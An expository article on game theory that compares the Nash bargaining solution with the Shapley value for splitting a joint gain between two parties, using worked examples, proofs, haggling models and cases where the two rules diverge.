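# Nash Bargaining Solution and Shapley Value: Dividing the Gain of Two Parties

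## The problem of dividing a joint gain, and the two rules

The Nash bargaining solution and the Shapley value are two rules for dividing what people gain by working together. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what the others do. John Nash published the bargaining solution in 1950 and had in mind cases such as wage talks and trade between two states. Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 for games with any number of players.

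The smallest case of dividing a joint gain has two parties. Ana and Ben have a joint project that sells for 100, and neither can make anything of it alone. Both gain from going ahead with any split that leaves each of them something, so the hard part is choosing the split. Every division of the full 100, from everything for Ana to everything for Ben, is equally efficient, and any change in the split gives one of them exactly what it takes from the other. Their contributions don't settle the split either. The whole 100 depends on each of them, so crediting both with everything that depends on them would take 200.

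### The terms

A coalition is a group of parties that acts together. Game theorists also count a single person as a coalition, so Ana and Ben can form three (Ana alone, Ben alone, and the pair). The worth of a coalition is the total it can secure for its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it as what the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the players outside it do. The characteristic function, written $v$, gives the worth of every coalition. For the project, $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 0$ and $v(AB) = 100$.

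A party's stand-alone worth is what it can get acting by itself. The surplus is the worth of the pair minus both stand-alone worths, which for Ana and Ben is $100 - 0 - 0 = 100$. Here the surplus equals the total. If Ana could sell her part alone for 20, the project would still bring in 100, but the surplus would drop to 80, because cooperation would add only 80 to what the two could get separately.

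The disagreement point, written $d$, is the pair of payoffs the parties actually receive if they reach no agreement. For Ana and Ben it is $(0, 0)$. These payoffs equal their stand-alone worths, but a stand-alone worth is defined differently, as what one party can guarantee by itself.

Writing the pair's worth as the single number 100 assumes transferable utility, which means that the parties can pass value between them one for one, as they can with money when each of them values it linearly. If Ana hands Ben 10, she is worse off by 10 and he is better off by 10, however much each had to begin with. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, split this into two assumptions that people often treat as one. The first, about tastes, is that a person's utility has the form $u(x) + \xi$, where $x$ is the outcome and $\xi$ is money received or paid, so that an extra unit of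 money always counts the same. That is a fair approximation when the sums at stake are small compared with the parties' incomes, and a poor one if Ben needs 40 by Friday to pay his rent.

The other assumption is that the rules permit payments. Kaneko and Wooders give the example of three voters choosing between two options by majority. Two of the voters gain 10 each from one option, and the third gains 15 from the other. If the voters may pay each other, they can share a total of 20 in any way they like, such as 5, 5 and 10. If they may not, then with the same tastes the only possible results are either 10, 10 and 0, or 0, 0 and 15. Ana and Ben sell their project for cash and can divide the cash as they please, so the assumption holds for them.

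### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Economists already knew this situation as bilateral monopoly, in which one seller faces one buyer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had covered it in 1944 as a special case of their general theory of games, but Nash pointed out that they had not tried to work out what taking part in such a game is worth to each player. He thought games with any number of players should have such values, and he set out to find them for two-player games.

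Nash's idealized bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured what they get in utility, on a scale based on choices between gambles. Suppose Ben is indifferent between getting 40 for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 has utility 1, then 40 has utility ½. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant gives a new scale that describes his preferences equally well.

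Every agreement the two could make is then a point in a plane, with one person's utility on each axis. Nash assumed that the set of these points is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it, because the bargainers can toss a coin, fair or weighted, to choose between two agreements. He also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so that a best point exists. He set both people's utilities to zero at the point where they don't cooperate. Later textbooks allow any utilities at this disagreement point and specify it separately. Manea (2016), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a bargaining problem as a pair $(U, d)$, where $U$ is the set of feasible utility pairs and $d$ is the disagreement point.

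Nash then used the axiomatic method, in which one lists the properties a solution ought to have and finds which solutions have them all. In a 1953 paper quoted in Serrano's *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004), he explained that the method is interesting because a few natural-looking properties can turn out to leave only one candidate. For bargaining, he used four properties.

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another feasible one would make both better off.
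- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same with the two people swapped, they get equal utility. For Nash this expressed equal bargaining skill.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become impossible, but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.
- Freedom to rescale: a change in the zero or the unit of one person's utility changes the numbers but not the agreement. Nash did not number this among his assumptions, because it was already part of his utility theory.

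Independence takes more thought than the other axioms. Suppose Ana and Ben would settle on a certain split, then learn that the sales contract caps Ana's share at 70. If their split gave her less than 70, the cap removes only agreements they would not have made. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise each other not to consider bargains outside some smaller set that contains it. Ben might still object that the cap weakens Ana's position and that a good rule should take this into account, and Nash's argument does not quite rule out that objection.

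The only rule with all four properties is the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max_{u \in U,\; u \ge d} \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Rescaling either person's utility doesn't change how the product of the two gains ranks agreements. Doubling the scale of Ana's utility, for example, doubles every product, so the order stays the same, but it could change a ranking by the sum of the two utilities. A small move along the edge of the feasible set raises the product if it increases one person's gain by a larger percentage than it cuts the other's.

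The proof starts with the feasible point that has the largest product, and chooses each person's unit so that this point becomes $(1, 1)$. No feasible point can then have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, the whole line segment from $(1, 1)$ to that point would be feasible, by convexity, and the product would rise above 1 just after leaving $(1, 1)$, which contradicts the choice of $(1, 1)$. The entire set therefore lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$, and fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side on that line. If the whole square were available, symmetry would put the solution on the diagonal and efficiency would put it on that line, so it would be $(1, 1)$. The real set lies within the square and contains $(1, 1)$, so by independence $(1, 1)$ is its solution too.

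Nash's own example involves no money. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them, which they may swap, and each man puts his own value on each object. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise their sum from 17 to 18 but lower their product to 56. Maximizing the sum would therefore leave the ball with Bill, but the sum has no meaning in Nash's theory because each man's unit of utility is arbitrary.

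### Shapley's value

Shapley had his rule by 1951, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, issued it as a memorandum, Shapley (1951), *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*. The version usually cited is Shapley (1953), *A value for n-person games*. It starts from a problem close to Nash's complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern. Game theory assumes that players can evaluate every prospect that might result from a game, including the prospect of having to play another game. If the theory can't assign a value to that prospect, it can analyze only situations in which games don't depend on other games. For example, when Ana is deciding whether to move to Ben's city, she needs to know beforehand what a negotiation with him would be worth to her.

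Shapley adopted the older theory up to the characteristic function, including its assumptions that utility is transferable and that the worths of the coalitions describe the game adequately. He then stated three axioms for a rule that assigns each player a number. Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives the axioms in their original form.

Symmetry means that names do not matter: relabel the players and their values move with the labels.

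Shapley's efficiency axiom applies to any group that includes every player who makes a difference, meaning that any coalition is worth exactly as much as its members from that group would be worth without the rest. The axiom requires the values of the group's members to add up to the group's worth. It follows that the values of all the players add up to the total, and that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. For example, suppose a neighbour who adds nothing joins Ana and Ben. The pair includes everyone who makes a difference, and so does the group of three. Both groups are worth 100, so the neighbour's value must be zero. Manea and most modern textbooks state the rule for players who add nothing as a separate axiom.

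Additivity concerns two games with the same players. If Ana and Ben have a second project, adding each coalition's worth in the two projects gives a combined game. Each player's value in the combined game must be the sum of that player's values in the two separate games.

These three axioms also allow only one rule. The proof starts with simple games, in which a coalition receives a fixed amount if it contains every member of a particular group, and nothing otherwise. In such a game, symmetry and efficiency require the group's members to share the amount equally and everyone else to get zero. Every characteristic function is a sum of such games, some possibly with negative amounts, so additivity determines the value of every game.

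The resulting formula has a convenient reading. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Credit each player with the marginal contribution, the amount by which the worth of those already present rises when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

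Here $n$ is the number of players and $S$ runs over all the coalitions without player $i$, including the empty one, whose worth is zero. The fraction in front is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can arrive in $|S|!$ different sequences, the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$, and there are $n!$ orders in all. With two players there are only two orders. Ana comes first and adds $v(A)$, or she comes second and adds $v(AB) - v(B)$, so

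$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(AB) - v(B)\bigr].$$

In his 1967 paper, Shapley offered the random arrivals as a convenient way to calculate, so nobody has to believe that Ana and Ben arrive in a random order.

Additivity is the Shapley value's weakest axiom. When two projects are discussed at the same time, Ana may give way on one to get more out of the other, so there is no clear reason why what she can expect from the joint negotiation should equal the sum of what she could expect from two separate ones. However, Basteck and Huettner (2023) replaced additivity with immunity to manipulation by coalitions: no coalition may gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by having a lower worth. Together with symmetry, efficiency and a zero payoff for players who add nothing, this condition again singles out the Shapley value. A critic who rejects the value therefore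 has to find fault with one of these conditions as well as with additivity.

### What each rule needs to know, and what its number means

Applying Nash's rule to the project requires the set of feasible utility pairs, which depends on how Ana and Ben each value money, including their attitudes to risk. If both value money linearly, the set is a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(100,0)$ and $(0,100)$. If Ben would take a certain 40 over a coin toss for 100, the outer edge of the triangle bulges outwards.

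Shapley's rule uses only the three worths, 0, 0 and 100. It ignores how Ben feels about a guaranteed 40 because the assumption of transferable utility already excludes such feelings. Shapley noted in 1967 that giving each coalition a single number means assuming that the players measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely. Kaneko and Wooders are more careful about what this implies. In their view, the characteristic function only describes which payoffs a coalition can reach, and people misread it when they think it compares one person's satisfaction with another's. The rule that someone then applies to it may still involve such comparisons.

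The characteristic function includes the worth of coalitions that have more than one player but not all of them, which Nash's problem lacks. With five players there are 25 such coalitions, and Shapley's formula uses the worth of each. With two players there are none, so ignoring them loses nothing. One can also translate in one direction, from the characteristic function to Nash's problem. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines transferable utility by the condition that a coalition can reach exactly those payoffs that add up to no more than its worth. For two players, this condition gives the triangle of feasible payoffs in Nash's problem, and the stand-alone worths can serve as the disagreement point. The two rules then give the same division.

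In the basic model, Nash and Shapley both left out threats that would hurt the person who makes them. If Ben could wreck Ana's workshop at some expense to himself, the amount Ana could guarantee herself would be very low. Shapley warned in 1967 that worths computed this way are too pessimistic for such threats. Nash's condition that neither person can affect the other without consent rules them out.

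The numbers in Nash's solution represent the satisfaction each person should expect from the situation, or what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each. Nash added that rational expectations must be realizable, so his solution is also an agreement the two could sign, and he supposed that two rational people would sign it.

Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. It is an estimate made before the game is played, and it need not match any possible outcome. The efficiency axiom makes this estimate optimistic. If people like Ana and Ben fail to agree one time in ten, their expected gains add up to 90, but their Shapley values still add up to 100. The value therefore estimates what the game is worth to players who are certain to cooperate fully. Nash's solution is optimistic in the same way, because it assumes that rational bargainers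 always reach an efficient agreement.

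## Why the two rules give two parties the same split

Both rules give Ana and Ben 50 each. This example doesn't show most of the calculation because both stand-alone worths are zero. If, as before, Ana could sell her part alone for 20, the worths would be $v(A) = 20$, $v(B) = 0$ and $v(AB) = 100$, and the surplus would be 80.

### Two derivations

Shapley's rule averages what each party adds over the two orders in which they could join.

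| Who joins first | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

For any worths, the two-player formula for the Shapley value rearranges to

$$\phi_A = v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)\bigr].$$

This equal surplus split gives each party its stand-alone worth plus half the surplus. Equal division would instead give Ana 50 no matter how much she could get alone.

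For Nash's rule, let the stand-alone worths serve as the disagreement point, so that $d = (20, 0)$. If Ana receives $x$, Ben receives $100 - x$, and the rule picks the $x$ that maximizes

$$(x - v(A))\,(100 - x - v(B)).$$

Ana's stand-alone worth is 20 and Ben's is 0, so their gains are $x - 20$ and $100 - x$, which add up to 80 whatever $x$ is. If one gain is $40 + t$ and the other $40 - t$, their product is $1600 - t^2$, which is largest when $t = 0$. Under Nash's rule, each therefore gains 40, and Ana receives 60. Splitting the 100 evenly would leave gains of 30 and 50, with a product of 1500. For any stand-alone worths with a positive surplus, the same reasoning gives $x = \tfrac{1}{2}[100 + v(A) - v(B)]$, which is Shapley's formula written another way.

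At the end of his 1950 paper, Nash worked out the case where the bargainers can also exchange money. If both value money roughly linearly, an object's utility to each person is the amount of money that person would find equally desirable, and the solution gives each bargainer "the same money profit". They choose the exchange of goods with the largest total gain, then use a cash payment to make their gains equal.

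Bill and Jack, the barterers in Nash's example, had no money, so Bill compensated Jack inefficiently by giving him the ball. If they had money and their utilities were in dollars, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5. The payment would turn their gains of $14 and $4 into $9 each. Shapley's rule also gives them $9 each, since each is worth $0 alone and the pair is worth $18.

Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2018), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, used both rules to work out how much a seller should pay a person whose recommendation makes a sale more likely. Suppose the seller's margin, the price minus the production cost, is 100, and a recommendation raises the chance of a sale from 0.2 to 0.5. The seller alone can expect 20, the recommender alone can earn nothing, and the two together can expect 50, so the surplus is 30. Both rules split this surplus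 equally, giving the seller $20 + 15 = 35$ and the recommender 15. If the seller instead paid only when a sale happened, the fee would be 30, because half the recommendations lead to a sale.

The seller is usually the only one who knows these probabilities and the margin. Dütting and colleagues proved that no payment rule can both pay the recommender anything and make honesty the seller's best policy. If the seller pretended that the recommendation raised the chance only to 0.3, the surplus would appear to be 10, the fee would fall to 5, and the seller would keep 45. Both rules are equally vulnerable to this misreporting because they use the same reported numbers.

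### How little of the axioms the result needs

Dütting and colleagues called the agreement surprising, because the two sets of axioms are quite different, but also intuitive, because two players can form only one coalition that matters and both sets include symmetry. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, gave a short proof that makes this precise. It uses three conditions:

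- The parties divide the whole worth of the pair.
- Parties who are interchangeable, in the sense that swapping them changes no worth, receive the same.
- If a party gets a fixed extra amount whether or not it cooperates, its payoff rises by exactly that amount and the other party's stays the same.

Subtracting Ana's 20 from the worth of every coalition she belongs to leaves 0 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 80 for the pair. The two are now interchangeable, so each receives 40. Adding the 20 back gives Ana 60 and leaves Ben with 40.

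The third condition is part of Nash's freedom to rescale, and in Shapley's system it follows from additivity. The game with worths 20, 0 and 100 is the sum of two games. In the first, the pair can make 80 together. In the second, Ana has 20 and Ben adds nothing. Ben therefore gets nothing from the second game, and Ana gets 20 from it and 40 from the first.

That use of additivity is much easier to accept than the general axiom, because Ana has nothing to negotiate about her own 20 and so can't trade concessions on it for concessions on the joint project. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of Nash's axioms, isn't needed here, because with transferable money the set of possible gains is already symmetric. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) makes the same point about two people with identical utility functions dividing a pie, where efficiency and symmetry are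 enough for an even split.

Rejecting independence or the general form of additivity therefore doesn't help someone who objects to the 60–40 division. A defender of equal division has to reject the third condition and argue that the 20 Ana could make alone should count towards her share of the 100. The only other option is to reject symmetry. Once the 20 is set aside, Ana and Ben look identical only because the model records nothing about them except the three worths, and they may differ in ways that matter, such as how hard each has worked.

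The agreement between Nash and Shapley is also weaker evidence for the equal surplus split than it first appears, because other rules that meet the three conditions give the same split. One is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, an alternative to Nash's. Serrano explains that it keeps efficiency, symmetry and the freedom to rescale, but drops independence. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain if the other gained nothing. Ana and Ben could each gain at most 80, so each again gains 40.

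Without symmetry, the split is not determined. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone, and it does not require similar players to be treated alike. In the recommendation example, the core contains every fee from 0 to 30.

### From two parties to any number

The equal surplus split for two parties can also be the starting point for building the whole Shapley value. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, did this as part of a new approach to the value. Their first idea addresses the problem that paying Ana and Ben everything they each add to the other would cost more than the project brings in. As Hart (1994) explains in *The Harsanyi Value*, the solution is to give every game a single number, called its potential, and pay each player the difference between the potential of the game with that player and the potential without.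 Only one way of choosing these numbers makes the payments add up to the total worth in every game, and those payments are the Shapley values.

A game with one player has a potential equal to that player's worth, so Ana's potential is 20 and Ben's is 0. If the pair's potential is $P$, Ana's payment is $P - 0$ and Ben's is $P - 20$. The payments must add up to 100, so $P = 60$, and Ana receives 60 and Ben 40.

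Their second idea is consistency. Suppose some players take the payments that a rule assigns them and leave, so the others face a smaller game. A coalition's worth in this game is what its members and the departed players could make together, minus what the rule would pay the departed players in a game among only these two groups. A rule is consistent if it gives the remaining players the same payments in the smaller game as in the original one.

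Suppose a designer who could raise the price from 100 to 130 joins Ana and Ben's original project. No one can earn anything unless both Ana and Ben take part. The designer adds 30 when joining last and otherwise nothing, so the Shapley value is 10 for the designer and 60 each for Ana and Ben. If Ben takes his 60 and leaves, 70 remains for Ana and the designer. Ana's worth without the designer is 50, because she and Ben would have made 100 and the Shapley value would have given him 50. The designer's worth without Ana is 0. The surplus is therefore 20, and splitting it equally gives Ana 60 and the designer 10, as before.

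Giving each of the three a third of the 130 fails this test. If Ben left with his 43⅓, Ana and the designer would have 86⅔ to share. Ana would take 50 plus half of the remaining 36⅔, or 68⅓, so she would have good reason to reopen the original agreement.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that a rule is consistent and gives any two parties the equal surplus split if, and only if, it is the Shapley value. The reasoning goes up one player at a time. Suppose a consistent rule matches the Shapley value in all games with fewer than $n$ players, but in some game with $n$ players it pays one of them, say Ana, $e$ more than her Shapley value. When she leaves, the other $n - 1$ players have $e$ less to divide than they would have had under the Shapley value, and their smaller game is otherwise the same. They divide it by the Shapley value, so each of them is short by $e/(n-1)$. Now run the argument again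 with Ben leaving instead. He is short by $e/(n-1)$, so each of those who stay, including Ana, must be ahead by that amount divided by $n-1$:

$$e = \frac{e}{(n-1)^2}.$$

With three or more players, only $e = 0$ satisfies this, but with two players the equation becomes $e = e$, which holds for any $e$.

Consistency therefore doesn't constrain the split between two parties, so Hart and Mas-Colell had to assume that the two share the surplus equally. Citing their theorem to persuade Ben that 40 is his proper share is circular, because the theorem assumes the equal split. From a different assumption about two parties, Hart and Mas-Colell used the same consistency condition to obtain weighted Shapley values, in which players have unequal claims from the start. Driessen states a version of the theorem that replaces the equal-split assumption with equal treatment of interchangeable players and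 the freedom to shift and rescale worths. His two-party proof rests on these conditions, so a reader who accepts them no longer has to assume the equal split.

*Consistency to the Values for Games* reports a related result by Evans that also starts from the two-party split. A random draw splits all the players into two camps and picks a leader for each. The two leaders bargain, and each then pays the members of their own camp. If the leaders divide the surplus equally, the Shapley value is the only rule that matches what players can expect from this procedure.

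### Support from models of haggling

Unlike the reasoning so far, Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes an actual negotiation, in simplified form. Ana proposes a division of the 100. Ben accepts, or he refuses and makes his own proposal one period later. They keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Neither can earn anything elsewhere. A sum received one period later is worth only $\delta$ times as much, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

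Any split could come out of this if empty threats worked. Ben could announce that he will refuse anything below 90, and Ana could believe him. Rubinstein therefore considered only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each party's plan remains in its own interest at every stage, including stages that the plans never reach. Exactly one outcome survives. Let $s$ be the share that the proposer keeps. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer and keeps $s$ one period later, which is worth $\delta s$ to him now. Ana has to offer him that much and has no reason to offer more. She keeps $1 - \delta s$, which must equal $s$, so

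$$s = \frac{1}{1+\delta}, \qquad 1 - s = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, Ana gets about 52.6 and Ben 47.4. With $\delta = 0.99$, which could mean that replies come faster, they get 50.25 and 49.75. As $\delta$ approaches 1, both shares approach one half.

The model also supports Nash's rule when utility is not linear in money. Serrano sets out the argument, which Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky gave in the 1980s. The agreement reached when Ana starts and the one reached when Ben starts have the same product of utilities, because in each the responder gets $\delta$ times the utility they would get as proposer. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the two agreements converge along the edge of the feasible set to the point where the product is largest, which is Nash's solution.

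The even split depends on equal patience. If $\delta$ is 0.98 for Ana and 0.99 for Ben, Ana gets only about 34 even though she makes the first offer. Both are very patient, but each period of delay reduces the value of Ana's share by 2% and Ben's by 1%, and that ratio determines the split however short the periods become. This difference does not affect the split under Shapley's rule, because the three worths are the same however patient Ana is.

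The split also depends on the rules of the negotiation. If Ana can make a single offer that Ben must take or leave, in the model she gets practically everything. The split is much more even when there are many rounds before a deadline. *Added Value in Trade*, a set of lecture slides, describes a hotel that can earn 1,000 a day over a 101-day season, but its union strikes until the two sides agree. They take turns making one offer a day. On the last day the union would make the offer and take the full 1,000. The day before, management would therefore have to offer the union 1,000 of the remaining 2,000. Working backwards to the first day, the union gets 51,000 and management 50,000. Because results like these depend on the details of the procedure, Serrano is reluctant to call them "foundations" of Nash's solution and thinks the axioms deserve that name more.

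Models without turns also produce equal shares. In a 1953 paper, Nash had the two parties state their demands simultaneously, with each receiving its demand if the two were compatible and nothing otherwise. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, so this game alone does not determine the split. Nash then made the parties slightly unsure of the total. Asking for one more unit now raises the risk of getting nothing by the same amount for either party, but the party with the larger share loses more if that happens. When both value money linearly, two demands can be an equilibrium only if they are equal.

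Rasmusen built a simpler model on the same intuition. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises its share but also the chance that the talks collapse. His first example has a single equilibrium, in which the parties split the money evenly when they agree and the talks collapse half the time, so Ana and Ben would each expect 25. Other versions of the model keep the even split and make the risk of collapse as small as one likes. Nash and Shapley both assume full cooperation. The even split can survive without that assumption, as it does in these models, but each party expects less than it would under full cooperation.

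Choosing the proposer at random removes the advantage of going first. In the case where Ana could get 20 alone, suppose a fair coin picks the proposer in each round, and a refusal ends the talks one time in ten, leaving Ana with her 20 and Ben with nothing. Suppose also that they expect 60 and 40 from the talks. When Ana proposes, she has to offer Ben what he can expect from refusing, which is $0.9 \times 40 = 36$, and she keeps 64. When Ben proposes, he has to offer her $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 20 = 56$. Her average is 60, as she expected, and it would be the same for any other chance of breakdown.

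*Bargaining and value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) analyses a bargaining procedure for any number of participants. The procedure leads to the Shapley value when utility is transferable, and to the Nash solution in pure bargaining, where only the whole group can create a surplus. Ana and Ben's project meets both conditions, because they can pay each other in cash and the two of them are the whole group.

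## When the two rules give two parties different splits

In the cases where the two rules agreed, Ana and Ben could pay each other in cash, both valued money linearly, they had equal weight, and each would have had exactly their stand-alone worth if the talks had failed. If any of these conditions changes, the two rules can give different splits, sometimes widely different ones.

### Barter

Bill and Jack, Nash's barterers, put these values on their nine objects.

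| Object | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Under Nash's rule, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 if they can only barter. If they can also use cash, and the numbers are read as dollars, each gains 9, which is also the Shapley split. The total gain is larger with cash, but Jack gains 4 more and Bill 3 less, so Bill has reason to insist on barter.

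No exchange of objects gives them 9 each. If Bill gains 9, Jack can gain at most 6, and only if they toss a coin for the knife. Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, counted 465 possible swaps, seven of which reach the maximum total gain of 18. In those seven, Bill gains 14, 16 or 18 and Jack gains 4, 2 or nothing, because Jack owns things that Bill badly wants and Bill owns little that Jack wants.

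Helmedag concluded that Bill and Jack should reject Nash's deal as Pareto-inferior because its total gain is only 17. The term normally means that another deal would make one person better off and nobody worse off, but every deal with a higher total leaves Jack with less than the 5 he gains from Nash's. The criticism works only if Bill can pay Jack the difference. Helmedag also observed, more convincingly, that if the two men swap one object at a time and both must gain from each swap, the ball never changes hands, because Jack values it at 1 and values none of his own objects at less. Bill then gains 14 and Jack gains 4, so they can reach Nash's deal, which includes the ball, only by agreeing to it as a package.

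Shapley's rule can't be applied to the barter case, because the pair's gain isn't a single number until someone decides how many of Jack's units equal one of Bill's. The efficient deal depends on that rate. If Jack is much richer, so that each unit in his column is worth ten dollars and each unit in Bill's is worth one, the efficient deal is for Jack to buy all five of Bill's objects. He pays $56 and each man gains $44, while the barter solution is unchanged.

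Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, connected the two rules through a player's attitude to strategic risk, the uncertainty that comes from dealing with other people rather than from chance. For a player who is neutral towards that risk, the Shapley value measures what a game with side payments is worth, and the Nash solution measures what a bargaining game without them is worth. On this account, Bill's 9 and 12 are the values of two different games, so they do not conflict.

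In other cases money helps both sides. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $300 and $100. If they separate, they earn $600 and $80 when the first vendor is at the beach, or $240 and $200 when the second is.

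Without payments, under Nash's rule, the vendors toss a fair coin for the beach, which gives them 420 and 140 on average, gains of 120 and 40. The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, makes the two gains equal by sending the first vendor to the beach a third of the time, for averages of 360 and 160. With payments, the first vendor always takes the beach and pays the other 160 to stay at the airport. This leaves them with 440 and 240, a gain of 140 each. The Nash, egalitarian and Shapley rules all give this split.

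### A party who dislikes risk

Let Ana and Ben have their cash back, but let Ben's utility from an amount $y$ be $\sqrt{y}$, while Ana's from $x$ is still $x$. Ben would accept a certain 25 in place of a coin toss for 100 or nothing, since both have a utility of 5 for him. Nash's rule now maximizes

$$x\,\sqrt{y} \quad \text{with} \quad x + y = 100.$$

When Ana has $x$ and Ben has $y$, moving one unit of money from her to him lowers her utility by a fraction of about $1/x$ and raises his by about $1/(2y)$. The product of their utilities is largest when these fractions are equal, at $x = 2y$, so Ana gets about 66.7 and Ben 33.3. The Shapley value, applied to the money, still gives them 50 each, because each can get 0 alone and they can get 100 together.

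The effect is smaller when Ben is less risk-averse. If he is indifferent between a certain 40 and the coin toss, and his utility is a power of money, Nash's rule gives him about 43. The effect also occurs under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives Ben less than half, 38.2, if his utility is the square root of money.

Whether risk aversion should cost Ben money depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to predict the split, its result makes sense when refusing an offer might end the talks. Ben minds that risk more than Ana does, so she can hold out for more. The more risk-averse player also gets the smaller share in Rasmusen's model of toughness.

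The Nash split is much harder to defend as a judgement about what Ben deserves. Dividing a certain 100 involves no gamble, and Ben's dislike of gambles does not change what the project produces. His share also depends on Ana knowing about that dislike. Nash assumed that the bargainers know each other's preferences, but if Ben could pass for someone who values money linearly, he would get 50, which is 16.7 more.

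The Shapley value doesn't justify the even split either, because the 50 comes from treating Ben's money as his utility. Someone who thinks risk aversion shouldn't matter needs a separate reason, perhaps that the parties should share the money equally however much utility each gets from it.

When the proceeds are uncertain, risk aversion affects who carries the risk as well as the split. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) expect agreements in joint ventures and insurance to trade risk for other payoffs. Suppose the project sells for 200 or for nothing, with equal chances. Half the proceeds would bring Ben 100 or nothing, which he values as much as a certain 25. Under Nash's rule, Ana carries all the risk and pays Ben 33.3 whatever happens, which leaves her 66.7 on average. Both prefer this to equal shares of the proceeds, which would bring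 Ana only 50 on average. But Ana needs 33.3 of her own to pay Ben if the project fails.

In 1969, Shapley published a way to extend his value to people like this Ben. The method multiplies each person's utility by some number, treats the multiplied utilities as transferable, and computes the ordinary Shapley value. The result is a solution if the parties can reach it without transferring any utility.

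The multipliers that work are 1 for Ana and 11.55 for Ben. When Ana gets 66.7 and Ben gets 33.3, Ben's utility of 5.77 becomes 66.7 after scaling. The total of 133.3 is the largest they can reach on this scale, and each already has half of it. The even split fails the test because it gives the largest total only if Ben's multiplier is 14.14. Ben then has 100 and Ana has 50, so Shapley's rule would require him to transfer 25 units of utility to her, which he has no means of doing.

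The method gives Nash's answer for Bill and Jack too. Jack's values are multiplied by 2.4, and each object goes to the man who now values it more. The ball goes to Jack (2.4 against 2), the knife goes to Bill (6 against 4.8), and the other objects also go where Nash sent them. Each man gains 12 on the new scale. The two answers always match for two parties when neither can create anything alone, because a point with the largest total and equal gains on the same scale also has the largest product of gains. Harsanyi's 1963 extension of the value also agrees with Nash here. So Ana and Ben get different answers from the two rules only if someone uses the transferable-utility version of the Shapley value where utility isn't transferable.

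### Unequal bargaining weights

Nash's symmetry axiom stands for equal bargaining skill. Without it, and apart from two extreme rules under which one party takes the whole gain, his other conditions leave one rule for each weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max\; (x - d_A)^{\alpha}\,(y - d_B)^{1-\alpha}.$$

When money is transferable and Ana and Ben both value it linearly, Ana gets her disagreement payoff plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the surplus, where $\alpha$ is her bargaining weight. In the case where she could make 20 alone, $\alpha = 0.7$ gives her $20 + 0.7 \times 80 = 76$ and leaves Ben 24, instead of the 60 and 40 they would get with equal weights.

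The ordinary Shapley value stays at 60 and 40, but a weighted version, in which some arrival orders are more likely than others, matches the new split. Ana adds 100 if she arrives last and 20 if she arrives first, so if she arrives last with probability 0.7, she adds $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 = 76$ on average. Every weight in Nash's rule has a matching arrival probability, so the two rules give different splits only if we apply the weight to one and not the other.

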